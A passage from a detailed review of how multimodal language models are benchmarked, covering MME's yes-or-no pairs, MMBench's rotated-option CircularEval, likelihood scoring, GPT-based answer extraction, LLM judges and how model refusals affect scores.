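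The cognition scores are weaker evidence of ability than they may look. Fourteen of the 30 models scored below the 300 points expected from coin-flipping, including LLaVA, which came fifth on perception. Only four scored above 400. On calculation, only five did better than expected from coin-flipping.

Fu and colleagues name four problems behind the wrong answers:

- Some models did not follow the instruction. They wrote a statement instead of beginning with yes or no, and the team counted such replies as wrong.
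- Some misperceived the image, for example by miscounting bananas or misreading characters. Changing one word in the question could also lead a model to contradict what it had just said about the same image.
- Some reasoned badly. One model wrote that a place was not an office but still answered yes when asked whether it was one, and another worked out a sum correctly before giving the wrong answer.
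- Some hallucinated objects that the question mentioned, and so kept answering yes.

The first and last of these can look like poor vision in the scores, because a model that recognizes an object may still reply in the wrong form or answer yes to every question.

For the reasoning failures, the team suggest adding a prompt such as "Let's think step by step". But their marking rule requires a reply to begin with yes or no, so a model that reasons first and ends with "so the answer is no" is marked wrong. To follow the rule, a model has to answer before it writes out any reasoning. MME would need to take the answer from the end of the reply to test whether reasoning helps.

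### Recognising an answer and producing one

Answering both questions in a pair correctly is good evidence that a model can tell a true claim about an image from one particular false claim. How much ability this shows depends on the false claim. If a photograph shows four bananas and the question with the answer "no" asks whether there are two, a model can pass even if it cannot tell four from five. GVTBench's counting questions are more demanding in this respect because the model has to give the number itself.

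A model may likewise accept the right name for an actor and reject a wrong one, yet be unable to name the actor when asked who is in the picture. If the wrong name belongs to a person of a different age or sex, the model may be able to reject it without recognising the actor. Asking about several similar alternatives would make the test stricter, and asking for the name would test something closer to what users usually want.

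MME also doesn't measure how well a model can describe or explain an image. In *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) object that neither MME's yes-or-no answers nor MMBench's multiple choice can fully capture open-ended conversation. MME's first author is a co-author of the survey. The objection is correct, but it applies to any benchmark with fixed answers, and LVLM-eHub's arena shows how noisy open-ended questions can be. A developer who wants to know whether a change has improved a model's recognition of landmarks may reasonably prefer 400 yes-or-no questions to a few hundred votes on answers to questions that visitors chose.

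### Can 20 images measure cognition?

The three smallest cognition subtasks cover less than their names suggest. Calculation covers simple addition and multiplication, translation runs only from Chinese to English, and the team describe both the translation and code problems as basic. These three subtasks account for three quarters of the cognition score with 60 images, and commonsense reasoning accounts for the remaining quarter with 70.

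A model can also score high on one subtask and low on another, which suggests that the subtasks don't measure a single ability. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 147.5 on translation but only 40 on calculation and 42.5 on code. GPT-4V scored 170 on code but only 75 on translation, the score expected from random guessing. A developer would learn more from the four separate scores than from their sum, but even the separate scores are rough. The calculation subtask has only 40 questions, two for each of 20 images. GPT-4V got the highest calculation score of any model, 130, by answering 30 questions correctly, including both questions for 11 of the images.

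A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because every cognition question requires perception as well. When a model rejects the correct result of a multiplication, it may have misread a digit or multiplied badly. Testing the models on the same problems as typed text could have separated these causes. If a model solved the typed version but failed on the photograph, its arithmetic would not be the cause.

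*MMEvalPro* (2024) builds a similar check into the test itself. It takes multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and adds two more to each, one about what is in the image and one about the knowledge needed. Its main score, genuine accuracy, gives credit only when a model answers all three correctly. MME's pairs are stricter than single questions because they test the same fact twice, while MMEvalPro's triplets test different steps towards an answer. The triplets can therefore show when a model picks the right option but fails the question about the image, or passes that question but fails the one about knowledge.

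Fu and colleagues accept in their 2024 survey that marking only the final answer "overlooks the crucial reasoning process". MME's first author later worked on *MME-CoT*, a benchmark by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues that evaluates the quality, robustness and efficiency of models' step-by-step reasoning in six areas, including mathematics, science and logic.

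## Multiple-choice questions with rotated options: MMBench

A model can't do well on MME's paired questions by giving the same answer every time. MMBench applies a similar idea to multiple choice. The model answers each question several times, with the options in different positions, and gets credit only if it is right every time. Liu and colleagues call this rule CircularEval. It sharply lowers most models' scores. Not all of this drop is evidence of position bias, because the rule also removes most of the marks that a model gets by guessing.

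### Twenty abilities

MMBench divides its questions into perception and reasoning, then into six groups, and finally into 20 abilities.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Examples of what a question asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Coarse perception | What kind of scene the image shows; how good the image quality is |
| Perception | Fine-grained, single-instance | Where an object is; what a piece of text says |
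| Perception | Fine-grained, cross-instance | How two objects compare; what action someone is performing |
| Reasoning | Attribute reasoning | What an object is for; what a person's job is |
| Reasoning | Relation reasoning | How two people are related; which player is closer to the ball |
| Reasoning | Logic reasoning | What a chart shows; what will happen next |

The team collected 10 to 50 example questions for each ability, which annotators used as patterns for more. In version 1.1, 2,590 of the 3,217 questions (80.5%) come from the internet. The rest come from the validation sets of public datasets such as COCO (179 questions) and ScienceQA (156). In 2023 the team had put the share from public datasets below 10%, compared with 19.5% in the later count.

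The first version, from 2023, had more than 75 questions for each ability, while version 1.1 has at least 125. For version 1.1, the team also describes filters to remove questions that a model can answer without the image and questions with wrong answers. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. For example, MiniGPT-4 (7B) scored 23.0% on the first and 30.5% on the second, and PandaGPT scored 30.6% and 39.7%. In both versions, the dev set is the 40% of questions with public answers, and the test set is the rest.

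MMBench also has a Chinese version. GPT-4 translated the questions, and people checked the translations. The images are the same, so a gap between a model's two scores reflects its command of the languages more than its vision. On the test set, GPT-4V scored 2.2 points lower in Chinese than in English, while InstructBLIP (13B) fell from 39.8% to 13.7%. Qwen-VL-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 3.3 points higher in Chinese.

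### One question, four passes

CircularEval asks a question as many times as it has options. After each pass, every option moves up one place and the first goes to the end. Suppose a chart shows how many children like each of four hobbies, the question is which hobby they like least, and the right answer is painting:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
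| 1 | Reading | Singing | Painting | Dancing | C | C |
| 2 | Singing | Painting | Dancing | Reading | B | B |
| 3 | Painting | Dancing | Reading | Singing | A | A |
| 4 | Dancing | Reading | Singing | Painting | D | A |

This model is right in three of the four passes and gets no credit. If it had failed the first pass, the tester could have skipped the other three, so the procedure usually takes fewer than four times as many queries as asking each question once.

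A model that guesses at random among $n$ options has these chances of getting credit:

$$P_{\text{one pass}} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad P_{\text{rotation}} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n}$$

With four options, rotation lowers the chance of getting a question right by random guessing from 25% to 1/256, or 0.4%. The chance is 1/27 with three options and still as high as 1/4 with two. A model that always picks the same letter scores zero with any number of options, because the correct answer occupies each position exactly once.

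However, these figures hold only if the model guesses afresh on each pass. A model that ignores the chart but always chooses "painting", on the assumption that children dislike it, will be right all four times. Rotation filters out inconsistent guesses, but not lucky guesses based on an option's content.

Rotation also tries only 4 of the 24 possible orders, and it can spoil a question whose options refer to each other. Both sample questions on predicting the future in the MMBench paper include the option "both A,B, and C", which stops making sense once it moves. This does little harm when the option is wrong, but if it were the right answer, the question would have no right answer after rotation.

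### Scores with and without rotation

Liu and colleagues compared CircularEval with single-pass evaluation on the dev split. With CircularEval, OpenFlamingo v2, an open model based on DeepMind's Flamingo, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, and GPT-4V fell 10.8 points to 74.3%. The gap between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 widened from 2.1 to 4.7 points.

Rotating the options can also change which of two models scores higher. In the 2023 version, InstructBLIP scored 61.3% and LLaVA 56.1% on a single pass, but with rotation InstructBLIP scored 36.0% and LLaVA 38.7%.

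Kosmos-2 rose from tenth place to second in that year's ranking, just behind Shikra, because it was marked differently from the other models. Its answers were marked by likelihood scoring, which compared the separate probabilities of the options and so gave the same result in any order. It kept its 58.2% when the options were rotated, while the other 15 models lost between 11 and 34 points. Liu and colleagues took the success of Shikra and Kosmos-2 as a sign that training on object locations helps. Shikra's result supports this, since it also came first when each question was asked only once, but Kosmos-2's result is much weaker evidence because its score still included marks that a model can win with a single guess.

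### Guessing or position bias?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models lose marks under rotation partly because they don't give the same answer when the prompt changes slightly. They also noticed that some models favoured certain letters. But scores would fall even if a model had no favourite letter and simply guessed when it didn't know. Suppose that every question has four options, and that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of them and guesses the rest at random. Its expected scores are

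$$S_{\text{one pass}} = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \qquad S_{\text{rotation}} = k + \frac{1-k}{256}$$

LLaVA-1.5 (7B) scored 73.7% on a single pass, which gives a $k$ of about 0.65 and an expected score of 65.1% with rotation. Guessing alone would lower its score by 8.6 points, but the actual drop was 11.2. The table shows the same calculation for the other models. The single-pass scores are the rotated scores plus the published drops.

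| Model | One pass | Rotation | Drop | Drop expected from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 | 34.1 | 20.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 56.8 | 32.7 | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 73.7 | 62.5 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 75.8 | 67.2 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4V | 85.1 | 74.3 | 10.8 | 4.9 |

Guessing explains most of the drop for the two LLaVA models, but it leaves about 10 points unexplained for MiniGPT-4 and 6 for GPT-4V.

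The assumption that each question has four options is nearly right. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,292 questions in the dev set and 4,876 prompts after rotation, an average of 3.8 options per question. Accounting for the questions with fewer options raises the expected drops by at most about 1.5 points. It also puts the score from guessing under rotation between 1% and 3%, so OpenFlamingo's 2.6% is no better than chance.

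A drop that matches the prediction for random guessing doesn't rule out position bias. LLaVA-1.5 (13B) has the best match in the table, but if it always chose A when it didn't know the answer, the expected drop would be almost the same, 8.1 points instead of 7.9. It would still be right about a quarter of the time on a single pass and never with rotation. The model probably doesn't guess at random, since *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that on hard questions it chose "A" nearly three times as often as expected, wherever that label stood in the list.

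A larger drop also has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others. It gets half of such questions right on a single pass but only 1 in 16 with rotation, a loss of 44 points, compared with 25 for a model that guesses among all four. Partial knowledge could therefore explain MiniGPT-4's unexpectedly large drop even if the model has no preference for a letter. GPT-4V may have lost points because it sometimes refused to answer, and rotation gives a model four chances to refuse.

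But random guessing cannot explain why two models change places. In the formulas, both scores rise with $k$, so the model that leads on one pass should also lead with rotation. InstructBLIP lost 25.3 points in 2023, about twice the 12.7 expected from guessing, while LLaVA lost 17.4 against an expected 14.4. InstructBLIP must have answered less consistently, because of the option letters, partial knowledge or something else.

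With rotation, the gap between the two LLaVA-1.5 models widens from 2.1 points to 4.7, but this increase is less informative. Removing the guesses would alone widen the gap to 2.8 points, and some of the remaining increase may be chance. On the larger test part, the gap with rotation was 3.5 points.

### Order effects in newer models

A model doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt, so some answers would change even if the options stayed in the same order. MMBench's comparison does not separate this variation from the effect of order. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tried to separate the two in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, an audit of 18 models. They asked each question with its options in six different orders and counted a flip if the chosen option changed at least once. For two Gemini models, they also repeated the questions six times with the options in the same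 order. These two models changed their answers substantially more often when the order changed, so the order itself affected their answers.

In May 2026 tests on multiple-choice questions, the flip rate was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7. It was far higher among small open models, reaching 79% for the smallest Qwen3.5-VL. Two of the three datasets used contain only text, so the rates may differ for questions about images.

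Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, used image questions, with seven open vision-language models. Reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of the answers on most datasets, and 30% to 45% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions. Zhang then used rotation to improve the answer instead of testing it. The method reads the probability $q_t(i)$ that the model gives to option $i$ in each of the $K$ rotations, averages the logarithms, and picks the option with the highest average:

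$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\log q_1(i) + \log q_2(i) + \dots + \log q_K(i)}{K}$$

If each position adds a fixed bonus to an option's score, averaging over the rotations cancels the bonuses, because every option receives each bonus once. Averaging raised accuracy in 24 of 28 combinations of Qwen model and dataset. In the painting example, it would probably have recovered the right answer, while CircularEval gives no credit. Averaging is better for getting the most accurate answer, but CircularEval is better for measuring how often the model repeats the right answer when the options move.

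MMBench's score combines accuracy and sensitivity to option order, which are different properties. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of text models, finds that the two can diverge, and that removing the dependence on order leaves accuracy almost unchanged. A model could score 60% on MMBench because it is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the others, or because it has an 88% chance of being right on each pass of every four-option question. Publishing a single-pass score alongside the rotated one would help distinguish these cases.

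Option order affects some tests more than others. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found that shuffling or relabelling the options had little effect in tests of video understanding.

Rotating the options also leaves other features of the prompt unchanged. Rosenthal and colleagues tested seven models with 48 formats that differed only in the option labels (such as A or a), the punctuation after them and the separators between options. Although they rotated the options every time, the models' rankings changed with the format. On the A-OKVQA dataset, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-lowest to first, a difference of nearly 50 points. One cause was that some models' tokenizers merge a bracket and the letter after it into a single token, so the letter never appears on its own.

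MMBench results changed less with the format. The same model ranked first in every format, although the lower ranks changed. Rosenthal and colleagues also tested each model with the format that had worked best for it on another dataset, and no MMBench score differed by more than 3.3 points from the model's score with the standard format. A difference of that size could still reorder models with close scores.

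Several members of the MMBench team now maintain *VLMEvalKit*, a toolkit that runs hundreds of benchmarks. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024) say that it can rotate the options in any of its multiple-choice tests. A score can therefore come from asking each question once or several times, and is hard to interpret unless the tester says which.

### A stronger language model behind the same encoder

GVTBench's team compared image encoders by keeping the language model fixed. The MMBench results allow the opposite comparison, because five of the tested models share the same CLIP encoder and the LLaVA design. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger language model raised the score. These are results on the test part of version 1.1, with rotation:

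| Language model | Overall | Coarse perception | Single-instance | Cross-instance | Attribute reasoning | Relation reasoning | Logic reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 63.4 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 57.7 | 77.6 | 56.2 | 33.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 66.9 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 60.3 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 35.9 |
| InternLM 7B | 65.9 | 72.6 | 68.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 63.2 | 37.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 71.6 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 44.6 |
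| InternLM2 20B | 72.3 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 68.2 | 78.4 | 69.4 | 46.2 |

Switching to a newer language model raised the score more than using a larger one. Replacing InternLM with InternLM2 at the same size added 5.7 points, while going from 7B to 20B added 0.7. This comparison is less controlled than GVTBench's, because a different team trained the InternLM versions and other training details may differ.

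When InternLM2 7B replaced Vicuna 7B as the language model, relation reasoning improved most, by 14 points, and logic reasoning improved by 11. The three perception scores also rose, by 7 to 9 points, although the encoder was the same. A better language model may make better use of the image vectors, understand the options better, or answer more consistently when the options are rotated. The perception scores therefore don't measure the encoder alone, and a developer can't tell from a low score which part of the model to improve.

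### What the options give away

A question is easy to answer when its wrong options are easy to reject, as with the false claims in MME. For many questions based on public datasets, the MMBench team took the wrong options from the labels or descriptions of other images, so a model shown a kitchen may only need to reject "beach" and "railway station". *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) makes the same objection to text benchmarks with four or five options, where a high score can reflect elimination and guessing as well as knowledge.

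A list of options can raise a model's score considerably. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two Qwen models scored 25 to 60 points higher with options than without. In *TRIAD* (2026), a test of ambiguous questions, the strongest model fell from 90.4% to 18.4% without the options. *TRIAD* is an extreme case because its options list the possible meanings of a question, which the model must otherwise find itself. MMBench's questions are mostly simpler, and the gap may be much smaller there.

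Higher scores would matter less if the models' ranking stayed the same. Rosenthal and colleagues compared rankings from multiple-choice and open answers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.67 and 0.52 on two datasets and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. They compared only a few models and did not include MMBench, but their results give little reason to assume that the model that is best at choosing answers is also best at producing them.

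### What all-or-nothing marking rewards

Suppose one model is always right on 60% of four-option questions and always wrong on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of being right on every pass of every question. The second model scores higher on a single pass, 80% to 60%, but lower with rotation, 41% to 60%, because it has to be right on all four passes. Someone who asks each question once would get more correct answers from the second model, but someone who needs to know in advance which kinds of question a model can handle may prefer the first.

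The same rule makes abilities harder to compare. A two-option question requires two correct answers and a four-option question requires four, so an ability with more two-option questions will look easier even if the model knows both equally well. Logic reasoning was the weakest group for nearly every model in version 1.1. In most cases the gap is probably too large for this effect to explain, but it could explain smaller differences between groups.

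The names of the abilities also reflect choices by Liu and colleagues, who describe their taxonomy as an initial version. They class "How many tennis balls are placed on the tennis racket?" as relation reasoning, while GVTBench and MME treat counting as perception. They class reading the tallest bar off a chart as logic reasoning, though it may depend more on perception than on logic. A developer who wants to act on a low score should read some of the questions behind it before deciding what the model cannot do.

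## Turning a free-text reply into a mark

Suppose a benchmark includes a photograph of a man on a bicycle and the question "What is the man riding?", with the options A. Horse, B. Bicycle, C. Motorcycle and D. Skateboard. A model outputs "A man is riding a bike along the beach." This reply is right, but it has no option letter and doesn't contain the word "bicycle". The table shows how five methods would mark it. First-word matching needs a yes-or-no question, so for that method the question is "Is the man riding a bicycle?"

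| Method | How it works | Mark for this reply | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-word matching (MME) | A script checks whether the reply begins with yes or no | Wrong | Fails every off-format reply, whatever the model saw |
| Regular expression | A script searches for a pattern, such as a capital letter on its own | Wrong, because it finds the "A" in "A man" and records "Horse" | A stricter pattern makes fewer false matches but misses more answers |
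| Answer extraction (MMBench) | A language model picks the option closest to the reply | Right, if it takes "bike" to mean bicycle and not motorcycle | May guess what the model meant, or answer the question itself |
| Likelihood scoring | A program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options | Right, if "Bicycle" has the highest probability | May favour short or common options |
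| LLM judge | A language model compares the reply with a reference answer | Probably right | May accept invented details, or reject true ones |

These methods also measure different things. The two scripts test whether a model can give the right answer in the expected form. Extraction mostly removes the requirement on form. Likelihood scoring measures which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability, even if it would never have written that answer. A judge's mark is another model's rating of how well the reply agrees with the reference.

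### What the scripts miss

On MME's translation subtask, MiniGPT-4 got all 40 yes-or-no questions wrong. A model that always said yes would have got 20 right, and the chance of missing all 40 by random guessing is about one in a trillion. MiniGPT-4's replies almost certainly began with neither yes nor no, which Fu and colleagues count as a wrong answer. Lynx got only 7 of the 40 calculation questions right, probably for the same reason. An accuracy far below 50% on MME is therefore better evidence that a model replied in the wrong format than that it has poor vision.

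Regular expressions can also favour some models over others. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of text models, the researchers first searched each reply for a phrase such as "the answer is". This worked on over 95% of replies from most models, but on only about 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models. If the researchers had not had other patterns to try, the DeepSeek models would have lost marks for their phrasing.

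### A language model that finds the option

Liu and colleagues extract answers for MMBench in two steps. A script first looks for an option letter in the reply. If it finds none, they give GPT-4 the question, the options and the reply, and GPT-4 returns the letter of the best match, or Z if the reply is far from every option. The table gives accuracy on the dev set with each question asked once.

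| Model | Replies the script could read (%) | Accuracy with the script alone | Points added by GPT-4 | Accuracy with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisualGLM | 64.8 | 39.9 | 23.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4V | 91.8 | 81.5 | 3.6 | 85.1 |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 93.6 | 57.1 | 4.3 | 61.4 |
| MiniCPM-V | 95.2 | 70.9 | 4.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5 | 81.8 | 0.8 | 82.6 |

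The team lists 12 models for which the script often failed. Adding GPT-4 to the script moves VisualGLM from last to eighth among these models, and Qwen-VL-Plus from sixth to fourth.

Off-format replies are poor evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. Dividing the points added by the share of replies that the script couldn't read gives a rough accuracy for those replies. VisualGLM got about 66% of them right, slightly more than the 62% it got on replies that the script could read. GPT-4V got about 44% right, compared with 89%, partly because some of its off-format replies were refusals.

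To check the extraction, volunteers read about 420 replies and chose the matching option themselves. GPT-4 made the same choice in 91.5% of cases. This doesn't mean that 8.5% of MMBench's marks are wrong, because the sample contained only replies that the script had failed to read. The share of all replies on which GPT-4 and a person would disagree is much smaller:

$$\text{VisualGLM: } 0.352 \times 0.085 \approx 3.0\% \qquad \text{GPT-4V: } 0.082 \times 0.085 \approx 0.7\%$$

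For LLaVA-1.5, the script could read over 99% of the replies, so the figure is below 0.1%. The effect on accuracy is even smaller, because confusing one wrong option with another doesn't change the mark. But the volunteers didn't check the replies the script could read, so the study didn't measure how often the script mistook a stray letter for the answer.

CircularEval increases the effect of extraction errors. If GPT-4 misread 3% of VisualGLM's replies independently, it would misread at least one of the four replies for about 11% of four-option questions. One misreading is enough to mark a question wrong, even if the model answered it correctly every time.

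An extractor that receives the question might also answer it instead of reading the reply. This probably didn't raise models' scores much on MMBench, where GPT-4 without the images scored only 2.9% with rotation. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read text in images, guards against this by instructing its GPT extractor not to infer missing answers or correct the model's reasoning.

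Newer studies suggest that extraction is reliable when a question has a few fixed options. In *SEAM* (2025), extractors with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters gave nearly identical results on GPT-4o's replies, though both were Qwen2.5 models and could share the same mistakes. An audit of 100 extractions in *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark for text models, found one doubtful case and one clear error, in which the extractor missed that the model had changed its answer partway through the reply.

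Extraction is harder with a long list of possible answers. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) covers tasks such as naming the species in a photograph. When a reply clearly contained an answer from the dataset's list, Qwen-2.5VL extracted it 97.93% of the time and Llama-3.2V 79.02%. But 34.64% of the free-form replies in the labelled sample gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Matching such a reply to the nearest label could mark a wrong answer as correct.

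### Reading probabilities instead of words

Likelihood scoring needs no extraction. *ReForm-Eval* (2023) chooses the option whose tokens have the highest total log-probability:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c^i} \sum_{t} \log P(c^i_t \mid v, q, c^i_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question and $c^i_t$ token $t$ of option $i$. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the logarithm. Each extra token can only lower the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. In ChEF, Shi and colleagues use perplexity, which normally corrects for this by averaging over the tokens.

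Capitalization can also affect the result. A model may split its probability between "True", "true" and "TRUE", so the probability of any one form understates the model's confidence in that answer. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest on detecting false statements about images, adds these probabilities before comparing true with false.

Likelihood scoring has two larger limits. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. And, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out, it doesn't let a model reason in writing before it answers. It is therefore a poor fit for models that work through a problem step by step.

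ReForm-Eval compared likelihood scoring with written answers. It converted 61 existing datasets, most of them into multiple choice, and tested 16 open models of about 7 billion parameters. For written answers, the prompt showed the format with an example question, "Can you see the image?", and its answer, "(A) Yes". Each question was asked several times with different instructions and shuffled options, and the results were averaged. Each cell below gives the result for written answers, then for likelihood scoring.

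| Model | Whole-image perception | Object-level perception | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5) | 71.2 / 60.4 | 78.1 / 75.6 | 2 / 4 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5) | 69.4 / 60.7 | 76.6 / 74.4 | 2 / 4 |
| Lynx | 59.5 / 66.1 | 62.6 / 76.2 | 5 / 3 |
| BLIVA | 41.7 / 64.9 | 43.4 / 78.2 | 8 / 2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 42.0 / 57.9 | 37.2 / 66.1 | 11 / 10 |
| LLaVA (Vicuna) | 28.7 / 61.0 | 34.4 / 70.3 | 11 / 8 |

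The ranks are only roughly comparable, because they cover eight abilities for written answers and six for likelihood scoring. The scores are clearer. In object-level perception, InstructBLIP leads LLaVA by 44 points with written answers and by 5 with likelihood scoring, so most of the 44-point lead has little to do with perceiving objects.

Format errors can't fully explain such gaps, which the team attributes to weak instruction following. On the converted VQAv2 questions, the share of replies that gave an option letter rose from 85% to 100% for LLaVA and from 63% to 100% for mPLUG-Owl when the prompt included the example. LLaVA scored 34.4 with the example in the prompt, so it probably often wrote a valid letter that didn't match the answer it preferred.

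Results from ChEF fit this explanation. Kosmos-2 scored 88.87% on CIFAR-10, where the candidates were object names, but only 32.82% on MMBench, where the candidates were letters and random choice would get 27.57%. The same model scored 58.2% in the MMBench team's own 2023 test, which used the options themselves as candidates. With likelihood scoring, a model still has to understand option letters if the letters are the candidates. Likelihood scoring doesn't eliminate yes-bias either, and LLaVA's accuracy on MME in ChEF was 50.17%, about the same as guessing.

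BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, when built on the language model FlanT5, did better with written answers than with ReForm-Eval's likelihood scoring on four of the six shared abilities. This may be because a model writing an answer is given all the options and can compare them, while the likelihood formula scores each option separately, apparently without showing the model the others.

### How much the prompt matters

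The ReForm-Eval team also measured how much models' answers changed with the prompt, using questions from ScienceQA. If a model chooses option $i$ in a share $p_i$ of the repeated tests, its instability on that question is the entropy

$$e = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Instability is zero if the model always chooses the same option. Averaged over all models, it was 0.16 when the team changed the instruction, 0.33 when they changed the option labels and 0.55 when they shuffled the options. With natural logarithms, a model that chose one option 76% of the time and another 24% would score 0.55. Likelihood scoring reduced the instability caused by changing the instruction to 0.05. Some of that reduction comes from removing the random sampling used to produce written answers, which is unrelated to prompts.

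Shi and colleagues call each combination of dataset, prompt, answering method and metric a recipe, and they designed ChEF so that they could change one part at a time. On CIFAR-10, free-text scores were much less steady than likelihood scores. They varied widely whether or not the marking script accepted synonyms, so better word matching would not have solved the problem.

On ScienceQA, having the models write out their reasoning raised accuracy slightly but didn't make the scores steadier. Letting a model write its reasoning and then comparing the probabilities of the options worked best. This also removes the objection that likelihood scoring leaves no room for reasoning.

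Shi and colleagues chose ChEF's default recipes mainly for their stability, but stability doesn't show that a recipe measures the right thing. For example, a model that always chose option A would get the same score under every wording.

A list of possible answers helps a model under both extraction and likelihood scoring. In *DatBench* (2026), average accuracy on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, fell from 77.56% to 40.53% when the questions were changed to require free-text answers. Random guessing among four options would account for only 7 or 8 percentage points of that drop.

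### A judge for open answers

*TinyLVLM-eHub* (Shao, Lei and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller version of LVLM-eHub, with about 50 examples from each of 42 datasets. It marks replies with ChatGPT instead of word matching. ChatGPT receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. It judges each reply under five prompts, and the majority verdict becomes the mark.

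Word matching fails correct paraphrases and can pass a reply that contradicts itself by affirming every possible answer. To see whether ChatGPT marked replies more accurately, the team compared both methods with human marks for 12 models on five datasets. ChatGPT's marks matched the human marks 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 86.3% for word matching. With only 250 replies per model, many of the differences between the two methods on single models could be due to chance.

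This 88.9% is worse than it looks beside MMBench's 91.5%, because it covers all the replies in the sample. About 11% of the marks therefore differed from a person's, compared with an estimated 3% on MMBench even for VisualGLM. Matching a reply to one of four options is easier than deciding whether an open answer is correct.

Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was the clearest exception. Word matching agreed with people on 92.0% of Bard's replies, while ChatGPT agreed with them on only 86.4%. Shao and colleagues suspect that Bard's long replies, which added irrelevant or invented material after the answer, misled ChatGPT. Using GPT-4 or Gemini Pro as the judge gave highly correlated overall scores, but judges that agree can still make the same mistakes.

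More recent studies of judges report high agreement, though some of their checks are weak. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared four judges on 250 replies to questions about images. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, and the correlation with human ratings was 0.82. However, the researchers chose equal numbers of replies from each part of the scoring range, which tends to raise correlations. When the judge and the human raters disagreed, the judge had usually matched keywords superficially or been too lenient.

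In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a human auditor accepted 718 of a judge's 719 decisions. The auditor was one of the authors and saw the judge's label before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. The judge also knew whether the text given to the model with the image was true or false. For a judge that didn't know this, agreement was 92.5% when the text was true and 85.7% when it was false.

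Specialised judges still make mistakes. *CompassVerifier* (2025) tested models that check text answers against a reference. The largest version of the paper's own checker was right 90.8% of the time on average, but only 84.1% in mathematics.

Another weakness of LAMM's GPT metric was that the judge couldn't see the picture. But according to *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges that receive the image still often fail to penalise replies that contradict it. Sometimes the judge itself misreads the image. In other cases it answers correctly when asked about the image directly, but accepts a plausible false claim when grading. An image can also distract the judge, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests whether adding an unnecessary one changes the verdict.

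### When the model declines to answer

GPT-4V came tenth in perception on MME, with 1,409.43 points. It got none of the 200 points for celebrities because it refused to identify them. With the best celebrity score of any model, 179.12, it would have had 1,588.55 points and come second. Random guessing on those questions would have added 75 points and put it eighth.

Nobody knows what GPT-4V would have scored on the celebrity subtask if it had answered, but the models can be compared without that subtask. Leaving it out for every model also puts GPT-4V second, with 1,409 points, behind WeMM with 1,443 and just ahead of InfMLLM with 1,407. GPT-4V's tenth place is therefore due to a policy about naming people, not to weaker perception on the rest of the test.

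Refusals matter less on MMBench, where GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of cases, Gemini Pro Vision in 1.6% and Qwen-VL-Max in 0.1%. About three quarters of the questions that GPT-4V refused were about celebrities. Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every refusal had been a correct answer:

| Model | Published score | With refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 75.4 | 75.5 |
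| GPT-4V | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 70.2 | 72.6 |

They consider the largest change, 2.4 points, insignificant, but GPT-4V moves ahead of Qwen-VL-Max. The recalculation gives an upper limit on GPT-4V's score, since it would probably have got some of those questions wrong.

Shao and colleagues avoided most refusals by removing images with human portraits and other sensitive content from TinyLVLM-eHub. This makes the comparison fairer but narrows what the benchmark covers. Publishing the refusal rate beside the score would let the benchmark keep those images and let readers distinguish a model's refusal policy from its ability. A user who needs faces identified has good reason to count a refusal as a failure, but a developer comparing image encoders does not.

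### Should following the format count?

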